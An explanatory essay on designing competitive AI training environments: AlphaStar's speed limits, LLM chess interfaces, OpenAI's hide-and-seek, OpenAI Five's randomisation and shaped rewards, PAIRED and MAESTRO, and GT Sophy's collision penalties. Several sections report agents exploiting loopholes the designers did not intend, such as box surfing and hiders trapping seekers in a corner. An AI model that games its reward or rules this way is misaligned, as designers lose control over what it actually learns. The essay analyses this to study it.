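Korzekwa argues for matching human limits because computers are already known to be faster than people and able to keep track of more things, so researchers learn little from a win that depends on speed. They want to know whether a program makes better decisions, and they can find out only by removing its other advantages. It is hard to decide which human to match, though. One professional in his sample won a game with a combat peak of only 215 actions a minute, while others may have reached 450.

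Others would let the agent use whatever advantages it has and judge it by its results. Canaan and colleagues cite an argument by Huang that AlphaStar's purpose is to develop methods for real problems, so it is good for the agent to find strategies that exploit its strengths. For example, there is no reason to make a program that balances a power grid react as slowly as a person. This argument is convincing when the aim is to get a task done, but less so when a match is meant to compare a program's strategic skill with a person's.

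Canaan and colleagues think no completely fair comparison between programs and people is possible, because they differ in much more than the interface. When Garry Kasparov played IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, he complained that it never needed rest and that he had not been able to study its earlier games. The researchers argue that a program could match people in a meaningful sense only if its body, mind and social surroundings were close to human.

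If no single setting is fair, researchers can report results under several. A reader of the news report on AlphaStar thought its headline, which gave the score as 10–1, should have given 10–0 for the version with the full view and 0–1 for the version with the camera. Reporting several settings may require training a separate agent for each, but it is the only one of the three approaches that shows the effect of a limit. A single match can't show that effect, however carefully the organisers choose the limits.

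### When language models play

The organisers of a chess match between two language models have to design an interface, even though clicking speed doesn't matter. They decide whether the models receive the position as text or an image, whether the models see a list of legal moves, how long they may think, and what happens after an illegal move.

How a game handles illegal moves can alone decide a match. Suppose a model proposes an illegal move 2% of the time and has to make 40 moves in a game. If the first illegal move forfeits the game, the model gets through all 40 moves only $0.98^{40}$, or 45%, of the time. With one retry per move, and assuming the second attempt is independent of the first, it gets through 98% of the time. Allowing a retry therefore shifts the test from mostly whether a model can keep track of the board towards how well it chooses between legal moves. Giving the model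 a list of legal moves removes most of the need to know the rules. Under a short time limit, a model that benefits from long reasoning may lose to a weaker one.

A league table of language models therefore ranks how well they play a game through a particular interface. An organiser could estimate the interface's effect by replaying the same pairings with and without retries, or with and without the list.

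### Choosing and checking a limit

The AlphaStar dispute suggests a way for designers to set limits on speed and vision:

1. **Measure people in the situations that decide games.** Professionals reach 600 actions a minute in StarCraft II, but rarely in battle. A designer who takes the limit from whole matches will allow an agent to fight much faster than any person.
2. **Cap each ability separately, and use short time windows for speed.** Even 22 actions in five seconds would allow all 22 in the first second, so a second cap over one second may be necessary. The agent should train under the same limits it will face in matches.
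3. **Read the commands at the agent's peaks.** AlphaStar's average rate was lower than MaNa's, and in their second game so was its peak. Many observers still complained soon after the January announcement that it was faster and more accurate than any person, and Korzekwa's reading of the commands showed why the totals were misleading.
4. **Train agents with the limit on and off, and compare how they play.** Win rates alone can't show whether a limit changed the agent's strategy. For StarCraft II, useful comparisons include which units the agents build, how often they split their armies, and whether they change plans when they are losing.

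## Varying the training conditions and choosing when to add a rule

A cap on speed or vision usually stays the same throughout training. Designers often randomise other conditions from one match to the next, such as the map or the players' starting strength. They also have to decide when in training to introduce a new rule. If they vary the conditions too little or introduce a rule at the wrong time, agents may never find a strategy that the rules reward.

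The most detailed evidence on variation comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI in a simulated arena with realistic physics. The agents kept changing their strategies over hundreds of millions of matches.

### Hiders, seekers, boxes and ramps

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The arena contains three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab and drag nearby objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it.

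A match lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward. At each step after that, each hider gains 1 point if the whole team is hidden and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker gets the opposite reward. Neither team earns anything for touching a box or a ramp.

An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square receives a penalty of 10. Without a boundary, hiders could run away, and Baker and colleagues saw some leave the arena while using boxes as shields. Hiders score only 2 points more per step when hidden than when in view, so a penalty of 10 at every step outside would outweigh the gain from escaping.

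The agents learned through self-play and went through six stages.

| Stage | New strategy | Matches played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls and lock the boxes | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building | 110 million |
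| 5 | Seekers ride on boxes to reach the fort | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues. Each new strategy made the other team's current one less useful. Ramps, for instance, were useless to the seekers until the hiders had forts.

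As in the commons game, reward was a poor indicator of these changes. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues recorded how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, and these measurements showed most of the stages.

### How seekers rode on boxes

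Seekers could ride on a box, which the researchers called box surfing, because an agent in the simulation moves by applying a force to itself, and the force works whether or not the agent is on the ground. Grabbing an object binds the agent to it. A seeker can drag an unlocked box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and grab it. When the seeker then pushes itself forward, the box moves with it. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because they have only the crate to push against.

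The researchers had expected the defence against ramps to be the last stage. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing had surprised them, and OpenAI wrote that it hadn't known its environment supported some of the strategies. Box surfing is a loophole because the rules permitted and rewarded it but nobody intended it.

The hiders responded by locking every box during the preparation phase, including those they didn't need for the fort. Larger teams could divide this work. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

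If the designers had let agents push only while standing on the floor, seekers could not have surfed and hiders would have had little reason to lock spare boxes. Locking them, the sixth stage, is therefore a sensible response to a flaw in the simulation, though someone who saw only the final agents might take it for ordinary caution.

Randomisation did not protect against the loophole. The walls, boxes and team sizes varied, but the force that moved an agent worked the same way in every match. Variation can discourage a strategy only if it changes something the strategy depends on.

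The locking rule shaped the strategies too. Baker and colleagues trained agents in a simpler arena with one room, two boxes and a ramp that nobody could lock. The hiders there pulled the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with the boxes.

### Adding food to the game

Baker and colleagues placed five pellets of food near the centre of the arena to see whether a second reward would change where hiders built their forts. A pellet gave the hiders 1 point per step, but only after the preparation phase, and only while a hider was close to the food and the whole team was hidden.

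The hiders learned to build their fort around the food and eat inside it. Their food consumption fell while the seekers were learning to chase, rose when the hiders began building forts, levelled off when the seekers discovered ramps, and rose again once the hiders could defend against ramps.

In another version, each pellet disappeared when a hider ate it, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. The fort now had to enclose the whole square, so its size determined whether the strategy was practical.

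| Side of the food area, as a share of the arena's | What the hiders learned |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | A large fort around the area, after 15 billion samples of play |
| 1/5 | The same, after 45 billion |
| 1/4 | A small fort for themselves, ignoring the food |

Making the square slightly larger tripled the training needed. After another small increase, the hiders did not learn to build the large fort and built the small one instead, though the large fort might still have earned them more reward.

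In a third version, seekers gained points and hiders lost points when seekers collected food, and the seekers again couldn't move themselves during the preparation phase. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, because the rules let hiders move the seekers, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

This version also penalised hiders for going near the walls after the preparation phase. Without that penalty, the hiders learned the trick in half the training, and one of them stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied from the start of the match, the hiders needed twice as much training and learned to push the seekers with a long box, which let them stay away from the walls.

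### How much variation the agents needed

Baker and colleagues then reduced the variation in the main game step by step. The table gives the main contrasts.

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | Random | None | 4 |
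| 1 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

With random walls, the agents reached all six stages even when the team size and the boxes stayed the same. Without walls, they reached at most four, and only when team sizes varied. Among the agents that stopped at two stages, some hiders never learned to build a proper fort and instead ran away, carrying boxes as shields.

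The walls may have mattered for reasons other than variety. Hiders often use an existing wall as one side of a fort, so in an open arena they need more boxes and more time. A fairer test would compare random walls with one fixed layout, but the table doesn't include one. The simpler arena with one room comes closest, since only its doors moved. Agents reached four stages there, but it had only two boxes, and the hiders could take the only ramp indoors, so the seekers had little chance to surf.

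The researchers kept the batch size constant in all these runs. A batch is the experience used for one adjustment of the policy, and its size alone can decide the outcome. The standard batch held 64,000 short chunks of play, while runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never reached the defence against ramps. Because the batch size was constant, smaller batches can't explain why agents stopped early in the plainer arenas, though larger batches might still have taken those agents further.

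### Why variety can make a strategy easier to find

Training under a wider range of conditions can speed up progress, even though it gives an agent more to learn. Agents have to find a strategy by chance before they can learn it, and some starting conditions make that much more likely.

Suppose a seeker with five actions needs one particular sequence of ten moves to use a ramp that always starts in the same distant place. As in grid soccer, random play will find the sequence about once in ten million attempts. Now suppose the ramp's position varies, and in 1% of matches it happens to start where three correct moves are enough. The chance of success in a random match is at least

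$$0.01 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{12{,}500},$$

which is nearly 800 times better. Once the seeker has learned what to do when the ramp is three moves away, it needs only one lucky move to succeed from four moves away. It can then work outwards to harder starts.

Variety also stops agents from settling on a strategy that suits only one arrangement. If the boxes and walls always start in the same places, hiders may find a corner that works well enough and have little reason to try anything else. In hide-and-seek, nobody has measured how much of the benefit comes from lucky starts and how much from preventing this.

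The range has to include some of these easy starts. If the ramp were ten moves away in every random position, the seeker would have more situations to learn but no better chance of finding the strategy.

Even the broad training did not produce skills that carried over reliably to other tasks. Baker and colleagues trained their hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks in the same kind of world. On three of them, the agents learned faster and scored higher than both agents with no earlier training and agents that had trained by exploring. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than the untrained ones, even though they had built forts before. The researchers suspect that the agents' building skills were too closely tied to the rest of their behaviour to reuse easily.

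### What OpenAI Five's training varied

OpenAI had used randomisation in Dota 2 before it built hide-and-seek. In March 2017, an early agent for one-on-one matches beat scripted opponents but played poorly against people. OpenAI then varied the units' health, speed, starting level and other properties during training, and the agent started beating humans. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, OpenAI increased the variation and the player began to lose.

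This suggests that the extra variation helped, but the agent had also trained for longer by the time of each improvement, and OpenAI published no comparison with an agent that trained equally long without the variation. A person who wins repeatedly has probably found situations that self-play rarely produces. Changing the units' properties produces some unfamiliar situations, but not necessarily the ones a human opponent would look for.

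The five-player system reused these randomisations and added others. Berner and colleagues describe the main ones:

- Heroes began with slightly different levels, gold, armour, speed, strength and other attributes.
- The system drew both teams' line-ups at random from the available heroes.
- A script normally bought each hero the same items, but in training it swapped, added or left out some of them. Agents therefore met opponents with unfamiliar equipment, although teams with random items also tended to play worse.
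- Roshan's health ranged from zero to its full value.

Randomizing Roshan's health worked like the lucky ramp. Suppose every health value up to the maximum is equally likely, and a weak team can remove only a tenth of the maximum before it has to retreat. The team would never win if Roshan always started at full health, but with random health it wins about one fight in ten, and one in five if it becomes twice as strong. The fights become more rewarding as the team improves, without anyone adjusting the range of health values.

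Agents also need to know which conditions they are in. A team that can see Roshan's health can learn to attack when it is low and wait when it is high. If the agents couldn't see it, they would have to learn one compromise for all health values, which might be wrong for the normal game.

It is hard to tell which of these randomisations mattered, because Berner and colleagues report an ablation of only one non-hero setting. That setting assigned heroes to parts of the map and penalised them for leaving. The engineers added it because their agents kept moving around as a group of five, but it brought little benefit, so a randomisation can address a real problem and still be unnecessary.

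### Introducing a rule gradually

Conditions can also change during training. When OpenAI added a new action or feature to its version of Dota 2, it tried to slowly raise the share of training games that used the addition from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating against fixed opponents fell as the share rose, the engineers went back and tried again more slowly.

OpenAI had learned the value of this from buyback, which lets a player spend gold to revive a dead hero immediately. At first, a script decided when to use it. When OpenAI handed the decision to the agents in every game at once, they made worse choices than the script. The agents then adapted the rest of their strategy to games in which teammates and opponents often misused buyback, and their overall skill dropped. Berner and colleagues thought the agents would probably have recovered, but only by using a great deal of computing power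 to relearn what they had known.

An example with invented numbers shows why a gradual change can avoid this. Suppose a team has learned to take risky fights late in the game, because the script will bring back any hero that matters. The habit gains the team 2 points in a game with the script. In a game where the agents control buyback badly, it costs them 3. If a share $p$ of training games use the new rule, the habit pays on average as long as

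$$2(1-p) > 3p,$$

or while $p$ is below 40%. An immediate switch sets $p$ to 100%, so training discourages the habit before the agents have learned to use buyback. With a share of 10%, the habit still pays, and the agents can practise the new decision in the meantime. Once their mistakes cost only 0.5 points, the habit pays up to a share of 80%. When the mistakes cost nothing, the designer can remove the script altogether.

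The example assumes that the agents play the same way in both kinds of game. If they can easily tell the two apart, they may learn a separate strategy for each, and the strategy for the old games will be of little use once those games disappear.

Some changes don't need this care. When Valve released a new version of Dota 2, OpenAI could often simply switch to it, because the old policy played well enough to adapt smoothly. The danger seems greatest when agents take over a decision that a script was already making well, since they start out worse than the script and everything else they have learned depends on that decision.

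The evidence for gradual introduction is OpenAI's experience during one long project, not a controlled comparison. The rating curve climbs more steeply around the handover in December 2018, but the rise is hard to interpret because OpenAI moved to a major new version of the game that month. OpenAI also rated every agent under the final rules, which put agents from before these changes at a disadvantage.

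### Why the Divine Rapier caused trouble only once

The order in which developers add rules can matter even when the final rules are the same. One case is the Divine Rapier, an item that its owner drops on death and either team can then pick up. OpenAI added it in November 2018, about five months into training, and noticed no harm.

Rerun, the second agent, trained with the final set of items from the start. As its heroes began to use the Rapier, its reward and its rating against fixed opponents fell. When OpenAI repeated the run without the Rapier, the rating continued to improve. A script bought the items, so the agents could not have learned not to buy the Rapier.

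Berner and colleagues suggest an explanation based on team spirit, the setting for how much of their reward heroes share with their team, but report no test of it. OpenAI Five's heroes shared all their reward by the time they encountered the Rapier, while Rerun's began by sharing only 30%. With less sharing, an expensive item that changes hands may make a hero's reward vary widely from game to game, which would prevent the agent from learning to estimate future reward reliably. Like the Q-learning agents in grid soccer, these agents use that estimate to judge whether an action was good.

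Suppose the Rapier is worth 5 points to whoever holds it. If a hero dies and a teammate picks it up, one hero loses 5 points and the other gains 5, so the team loses nothing. When the heroes share all their reward, the gain and the loss cancel out. But if an enemy picks it up, the team is worse off, and sharing reward doesn't cancel the loss. Team spirit could therefore explain only part of the difference.

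Skill may also explain some of it. Beginners die often and would keep dropping the Rapier, while agents with five months of training die less often. OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by adding the Rapier late for agents that share little reward, and early for agents that share all of it. If skill is the cause, only the agents that got the item early should struggle.

### Letting an algorithm choose the conditions

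OpenAI's engineers chose these ranges and schedules by hand. Since 2020, researchers have developed algorithms that choose training conditions based on what the agent still has to learn, an approach called unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies a game with adjustable settings, such as the positions of walls. Each choice of settings is called a level, and the algorithm decides which levels the agent trains on.

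*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) explains why two obvious methods of generating training levels fail. Random levels rarely contain interesting structures, since scattered blocks seldom form a maze. An algorithm that designs levels to minimize the agent's score will build mazes with no way out.

Their method, PAIRED, looks for high regret instead, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. Nobody knows the best possible score, so PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its score as a substitute:

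$$\text{regret} = U(\text{second agent}) - U(\text{agent in training}).$$

Suppose reaching the exit of a maze earns 1 point. An impossible maze has a regret of $0 - 0 = 0$, and a trivial one has a regret of $1 - 1 = 0$. A maze that only the second agent can solve has a regret of $1 - 0 = 1$, so the algorithm that designs the mazes is rewarded for making them hard but solvable. Once the first agent learns to solve these mazes, their regret falls to 0, and the algorithm has to produce harder ones.

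In competitive games, the difficulty of a level also depends on the opponent. An open arena may be hard against an opponent that attacks head-on, and one full of corridors against a defensive one. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with this table of an agent's regret.

| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
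| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

An algorithm that picks the level and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, will choose level 3 and opponent C, where the regret is 0.4. But the agent has more to learn from level 1 against opponent A, where the regret is 0.6.

Their algorithm, also called MAESTRO, therefore chooses the two together:

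1. It keeps frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training to serve as opponents. Each has its own list of the levels on which the agent's estimated regret against it is highest.
2. It usually picks the opponent whose list contains the highest regret of all. Every other opponent keeps a small chance of selection, so the agent doesn't forget how to play against it.
3. In some matches, it takes a level from that opponent's list, and the agent learns from the result.
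4. In the others, it generates a random level and has the agent play it without learning. If the estimated regret is high enough, the level joins the list.
5. After many matches, it adds a frozen copy of the current agent to the opponents, with an empty list.

The opponents have to be frozen because regret depends on how they play. If they kept learning, the regret values in their lists would soon be out of date.

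Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in two games, a version of Laser Tag and a two-player car race. They compared it with six combinations of existing methods for choosing levels and opponents, on 13 Laser Tag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks that none of the agents had trained on. MAESTRO's agents did best overall in both games. On average across four Laser Tag levels and three tracks, they also beat specialists that had each trained on a single target level or track.

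The comparison with the specialists is not entirely even. Both kinds of agent had the same number of learning updates, but MAESTRO also plays matches just to evaluate new levels, and those don't count as updates. Still, a specialist that practises on one track against copies of itself can become very good at only a narrow style of racing, so more variety could plausibly make an agent harder to beat even on that track.

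MAESTRO chose different levels as the opponents improved. In Laser Tag, it kept adding walls. It enlarged the arena at first but later shrank it, because small arenas forced the agent to face its strong opponents sooner. A designer who set an easy-to-hard schedule in advance would probably have kept enlarging the arena.

MAESTRO has a limited mathematical guarantee. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's policy is a best response to opponents on the levels with the highest regret. It is an open question whether training reaches an equilibrium, and in practice the algorithm can only estimate regret.

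### Better estimates, and games with human partners

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that these estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. One common estimate compares an agent's expected score on a level with the best score it has achieved there. The agent can then appear to have nothing to learn from a level it has never solved. Mead and colleagues propose a different estimate, which outperformed the existing ones in their experiments.

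*TRACED* (2025) adds a measure of how training on one task changes the regret on others, to favour tasks that also help the agent with other tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) replaces regret with learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. A simple score for learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent solves the level. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds.

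Learnability would need some adjustment for self-play. In a symmetrical game, an agent beats an exact copy of itself about half the time on every level, so every level would get the same high score. Playing against frozen older copies of the agent, as in MAESTRO, would avoid this because the agent's win rate against them can differ from level to level.

These newer methods mostly concern what a single learning agent should train on. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) covers more than one player, extending MAESTRO's approach from competition to cooperation with people the agent has never met. For competitive games, the main evidence is still from 2023, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses the same MAESTRO experiments to argue for choosing levels and opponents together.

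These algorithms can vary only what the designer has made adjustable. In hide-and-seek, such an algorithm could have chosen where to put the walls and how many boxes to provide, but it could not have stopped seekers from surfing unless the designer had thought to make the movement rule adjustable.

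## Using rewards and penalties to constrain play

A designer who finds an unwanted strategy, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek, can respond with a hard rule that makes the action impossible or a penalty that reduces the agent's reward for taking it. With a penalty, the agent will still do so whenever the action gains more reward than the penalty removes.

Suppose a racing agent earns points for progress and can cut four corners, gaining 1, 2, 5 and 8 points. With a penalty of 3 points per cut, the agent still cuts the 5-point and 8-point corners. With a penalty of 6, it still cuts the 8-point corner. To stop all cutting, the designer has to set the penalty above 8, which requires knowing how many points the most valuable cut gains. A wall along the inside of each corner would prevent cutting without that knowledge.

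Hard rules are easiest to write when the designer can identify the forbidden action in advance. In OpenAI Five, simple filters checked which actions were possible at each step, for example whether a spell was ready to use again, and the agent chose only from the possible ones. A collision between two cars is harder to forbid because it depends on what both drivers do, not on a single action, and the same braking or steering is harmless when no other car is near.

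### Racing etiquette in Gran Turismo

Sony AI built Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, to race against the best human players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation game. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe rewarding GT Sophy for progress along the track. Within a day or two of training, it could lap faster than 95% of the players in their comparison data.

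To discourage corner cutting, the researchers withheld the progress reward while the car was off the track and added a penalty that, on most tracks, grew with the square of its speed. In solo driving on one track, agents with this penalty kept within the track's limits on 98% of laps. Agents without it did so on 90% of laps, and their laps were 0.6 seconds slower.

Contact with other cars was a harder problem because human judges, called stewards, decide penalties using ambiguous rules. They usually accept a small accidental bump, but they also consider how the contact affects the other car. A penalised driver must slow to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track. The game gave GT Sophy data on when cars touched, but not on whether a steward would object.

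The agent would probably have learned little from the slowdown alone. GT Sophy made ten decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.9896, which gave it a horizon of about ten seconds. Time lost a minute after a collision would count for only $0.9896^{600}$, or about 0.2%, of its full value. The researchers therefore needed penalties that applied at the moment of contact.

Wurman and colleagues first tried to penalise the agent according to how much it was to blame for a collision. As their formulas for blame became more detailed, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. The researchers don't explain why. A likely reason is that the agent received no penalty for collisions wrongly classed as not its fault, so training favoured moves that led to them.

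For the final races, they penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added two further penalties:

- The agent paid extra for hitting a car in front, in proportion to the square of the difference in velocity. Hitting a car while travelling 20 km/h faster than it cost four times as much as hitting it at 10 km/h faster.
- On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, the agent paid a further fixed amount for running into the back or side of a car on a straight. It also paid this for any collision in a bend, unless another car had hit it from behind.

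In symbols, the penalty for hitting a car in front is

$$R_{\text{rear}} = -\sum_i c_i\, f_i\, \lVert v - v_i \rVert^2,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the agent is touching car $i$ and 0 otherwise, $f_i$ is 1 if that car is ahead and 0 otherwise, and $v$ and $v_i$ are the two cars' velocities. The researchers added the Sarthe penalty because simply raising the charge for all collisions had made the agent very timid.

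### How the size of a penalty changes driving

One penalty can produce both aggressive and timid driving. Suppose, in another invented example, that overtaking is worth 2 points and the agent has three chances to pass, with collision risks of 2%, 10% and 50%. If a collision has probability $p$ and a penalty of $c$ points, an attempt raises the agent's expected score when $2 > pc$.

| Penalty for a collision | Passes worth attempting |
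|---|---|
| 2 | All three |
| 10 | Those with a 2% or 10% risk |
| 40 | Only the one with a 2% risk |
| 200 | None |

A penalty that ignores fault gives the agent a further reason to be timid, because it counts rivals' bad driving against the agent as well as its own. Suppose a rival lunges towards the agent, and there is a 10% chance that they touch if the agent holds its line. With a penalty of 40, holding the line loses 4 points on average, so the agent does better to move aside and give up a place worth 2.

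GT Sophy showed the same pattern. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, agents with too strong a collision penalty avoided passing and gave up their line to get out of opponents' way. One reviewer suggested cutting the discussion of etiquette because it seemed to mean only that certain collisions were not allowed. The researchers replied that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable contact is imprecise and depends on context. Both a detailed definition of blame and a heavy penalty for all contact had produced bad drivers, which supports their view.

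GT Sophy's developers also tested the penalties by training agents with parts of them removed, then racing four of these agents against four copies of the final GT Sophy. The agents with reduced penalties were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting.

Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers, which were slower, learned to be too aggressive, while those that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. The right penalty therefore depends on the training opponents, because they affect how often an attempted pass ends in a collision.

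Self-play caused a related problem, because an agent that has only followed copies of itself can run into the back of a human's car if the human brakes a fraction of a second earlier than a copy would. The researchers therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of earlier agents and the game's built-in drivers.

### The two matches of 2021

On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best players on three tracks, with double points for the last race. The human team won 86–70. An early version of the paper, *Training Champion-level Race Car Drivers Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that GT Sophy won two of the three races, but the team score counted every car's finishing position.

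GT Sophy was fast enough. At the same event, none of three top drivers could beat its lap times on an empty track. But the researchers found it timid around other cars. During the last team race, it slowed down and moved over to let a human driver pass. It also started races badly and struggled to catch cars 50 to 70 metres ahead.

Tests against other AIs could easily miss this timidity. According to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022), agents sometimes moved aside when a human driver lunged at them from a safe distance, and AI opponents had never lunged at them this way.

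GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104–52 and took first and second place in every race. By then, the researchers had enlarged its network, changed the training situations, improved the mix of opponents and slightly adjusted the rewards. They had also replaced two specialised policies, one for speed and one for traffic, with a single policy for nearly all the racing.

Because so much else changed, the two scores can't show how much the adjusted rewards helped. The researchers say they fixed the weaknesses from July mainly by changing the training situations, so something other than a smaller penalty may have fixed the timid driving. They also noticed that the human drivers struggled more in October, but could not say whether GT Sophy was the reason. In the researchers' own tests, the October agents consistently beat the July ones, but races between AIs are a poor test of how an agent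 reacts to people.

The October agents still had some trouble with racing etiquette. In the last race, they received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The start was especially difficult because all eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a series of tight bends. The researchers tried many versions of the reward before test drivers accepted an agent's starts, and they used that agent only for the first 2,100 metres. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver and fell to last place before recovering to win.

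### Why a bonus can need a matching penalty

When the researchers rewarded GT Sophy only for progress, it learned to follow a fast opponent rather than race it, collecting its reward without risking a collision. They added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them.

The penalty prevented the agent from collecting points by passing the same car repeatedly. If the agent earned 10 points for gaining ten metres on a rival and lost nothing for dropping back, it could repeat the manoeuvre and earn points each time. With the matching penalty, each round trip earns $10 - 10 = 0$. In a test against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, removing the whole passing reward reduced the team's average score from 19.7 to 14.9 points, out of 39 available per race.

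The reward may also have encouraged pointless fights. J. Christian Gerdes, a researcher on automated race cars who reviewed the paper, noticed that three GT Sophy cars running close together fell behind the leaders in one of the July races. He suspected that the reward for passing covered too short a period. An experienced driver would follow the car in front, catch the leaders and pass later. His explanation fits a horizon of about ten seconds, but it is based on a single race. The researchers agreed more generally that GT Sophy could not yet plan a race strategically.

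### How OpenAI Five's rewards worked

OpenAI Five's shaped reward set prices for many more events. The engineers chose the prices at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota 2 and changed them little afterwards. Berner and colleagues list all of them, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, an important enemy building | 6 | Every hero on the team |
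| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |

Killing an enemy carries a negative reward because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have rewards of their own. The engineers thought the total was too high and used the penalty to reduce it. The effect of a reward or penalty on play therefore depends on what else the same action earns.

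Heroes grow much stronger during a game and so collect more rewards later. To stop the late game from dominating training, the engineers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{t/10}$, where $t$ is the time in minutes. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks earned only about 1.3, while winning still earned 5.

When OpenAI Five was trained to play Dota 2 against copies of itself, each hero's reward was what it had earned minus the enemy team's average. If every hero on both teams collects 500 gold, each one earns 3 points and loses 3, so nobody benefits. Without the subtraction, two copies of the agent could both earn high rewards by leaving each other alone.

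OpenAI ultimately cared only about winning. In a small experiment, agents whose reward depended only on whether they won or lost still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but much more slowly. They seemed weaker early in a game and better at coordinating fights near the end. These agents also had a horizon of an hour instead of three minutes, so the reward may not explain all of the difference.

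Training with shaped reward can also miss improvements. While investigating a failed update, an engineer found that setting 128 of the network's learned values to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. The altered agent earned about the same shaped reward, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never found the improvement.

### Sharing reward within a team

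Five heroes act at once, so each one has to learn which results were due to its own actions. The team spirit setting, written $\tau$, controls how much of their reward they share. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar{\rho}$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}.$$

With $\tau = 0$, each hero keeps what it earns. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive the average.

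Suppose each hero on a team of five receives a weighted average of its own reward and the team's average reward, with weight $\tau$ on the team's average. If a hero sacrifices itself, losing 1 point, so that a teammate gains 4, the team's average reward is $(4-1)/5 = 0.6$. The hero's reward for the sacrifice is $-(1-\tau) + 0.6\tau$, which is positive only if $\tau$ is above 0.625. But a high $\tau$ also makes learning harder early in training. When $\tau = 1$, a hero that makes a good attack receives only a fifth of the reward for it, mixed with the results of whatever its four teammates were doing.

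The early training results fit this trade-off. OpenAI rated its agents on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat OG scored 254. Agents with no reward sharing improved fastest up to a rating of about 125, but agents with a team spirit of 0.5 were the quickest to reach 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to be best later, because it matches the team's real goal, but the experiment covered only early training.

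### The lane penalty

OpenAI's agents kept forming a group of five. To break it up, the engineers randomly assigned each hero to certain of the three lanes, the main paths between the bases, and penalized it 0.15 points for every second it spent elsewhere.

The penalty for leaving a lane was equivalent to losing 25 gold a second, since each unit of gold was worth 0.006 points. A hero that left its lane for ten seconds to help a teammate had to gain the equivalent of 250 gold to break even.

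The later ablation found little benefit from the penalty, but it measured the agents' strength, not where their heroes went. The penalty could therefore have spread the heroes out without improving the team. The agents might also have stopped grouping without the penalty as they learned what the other lanes were worth. The final OpenAI Five moved heroes between parts of the map much more often than people do, so strong play evidently did not require keeping to assigned lanes.

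Such a fix can easily stay in place untested. If the heroes had spread out after the penalty was added, it would have seemed to work, even if further training alone would have had the same effect. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they kept many details of their system, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests, because full experiments were too expensive. But an untested penalty keeps discouraging every useful move that happens to trigger it.

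### Language models told to win at chess

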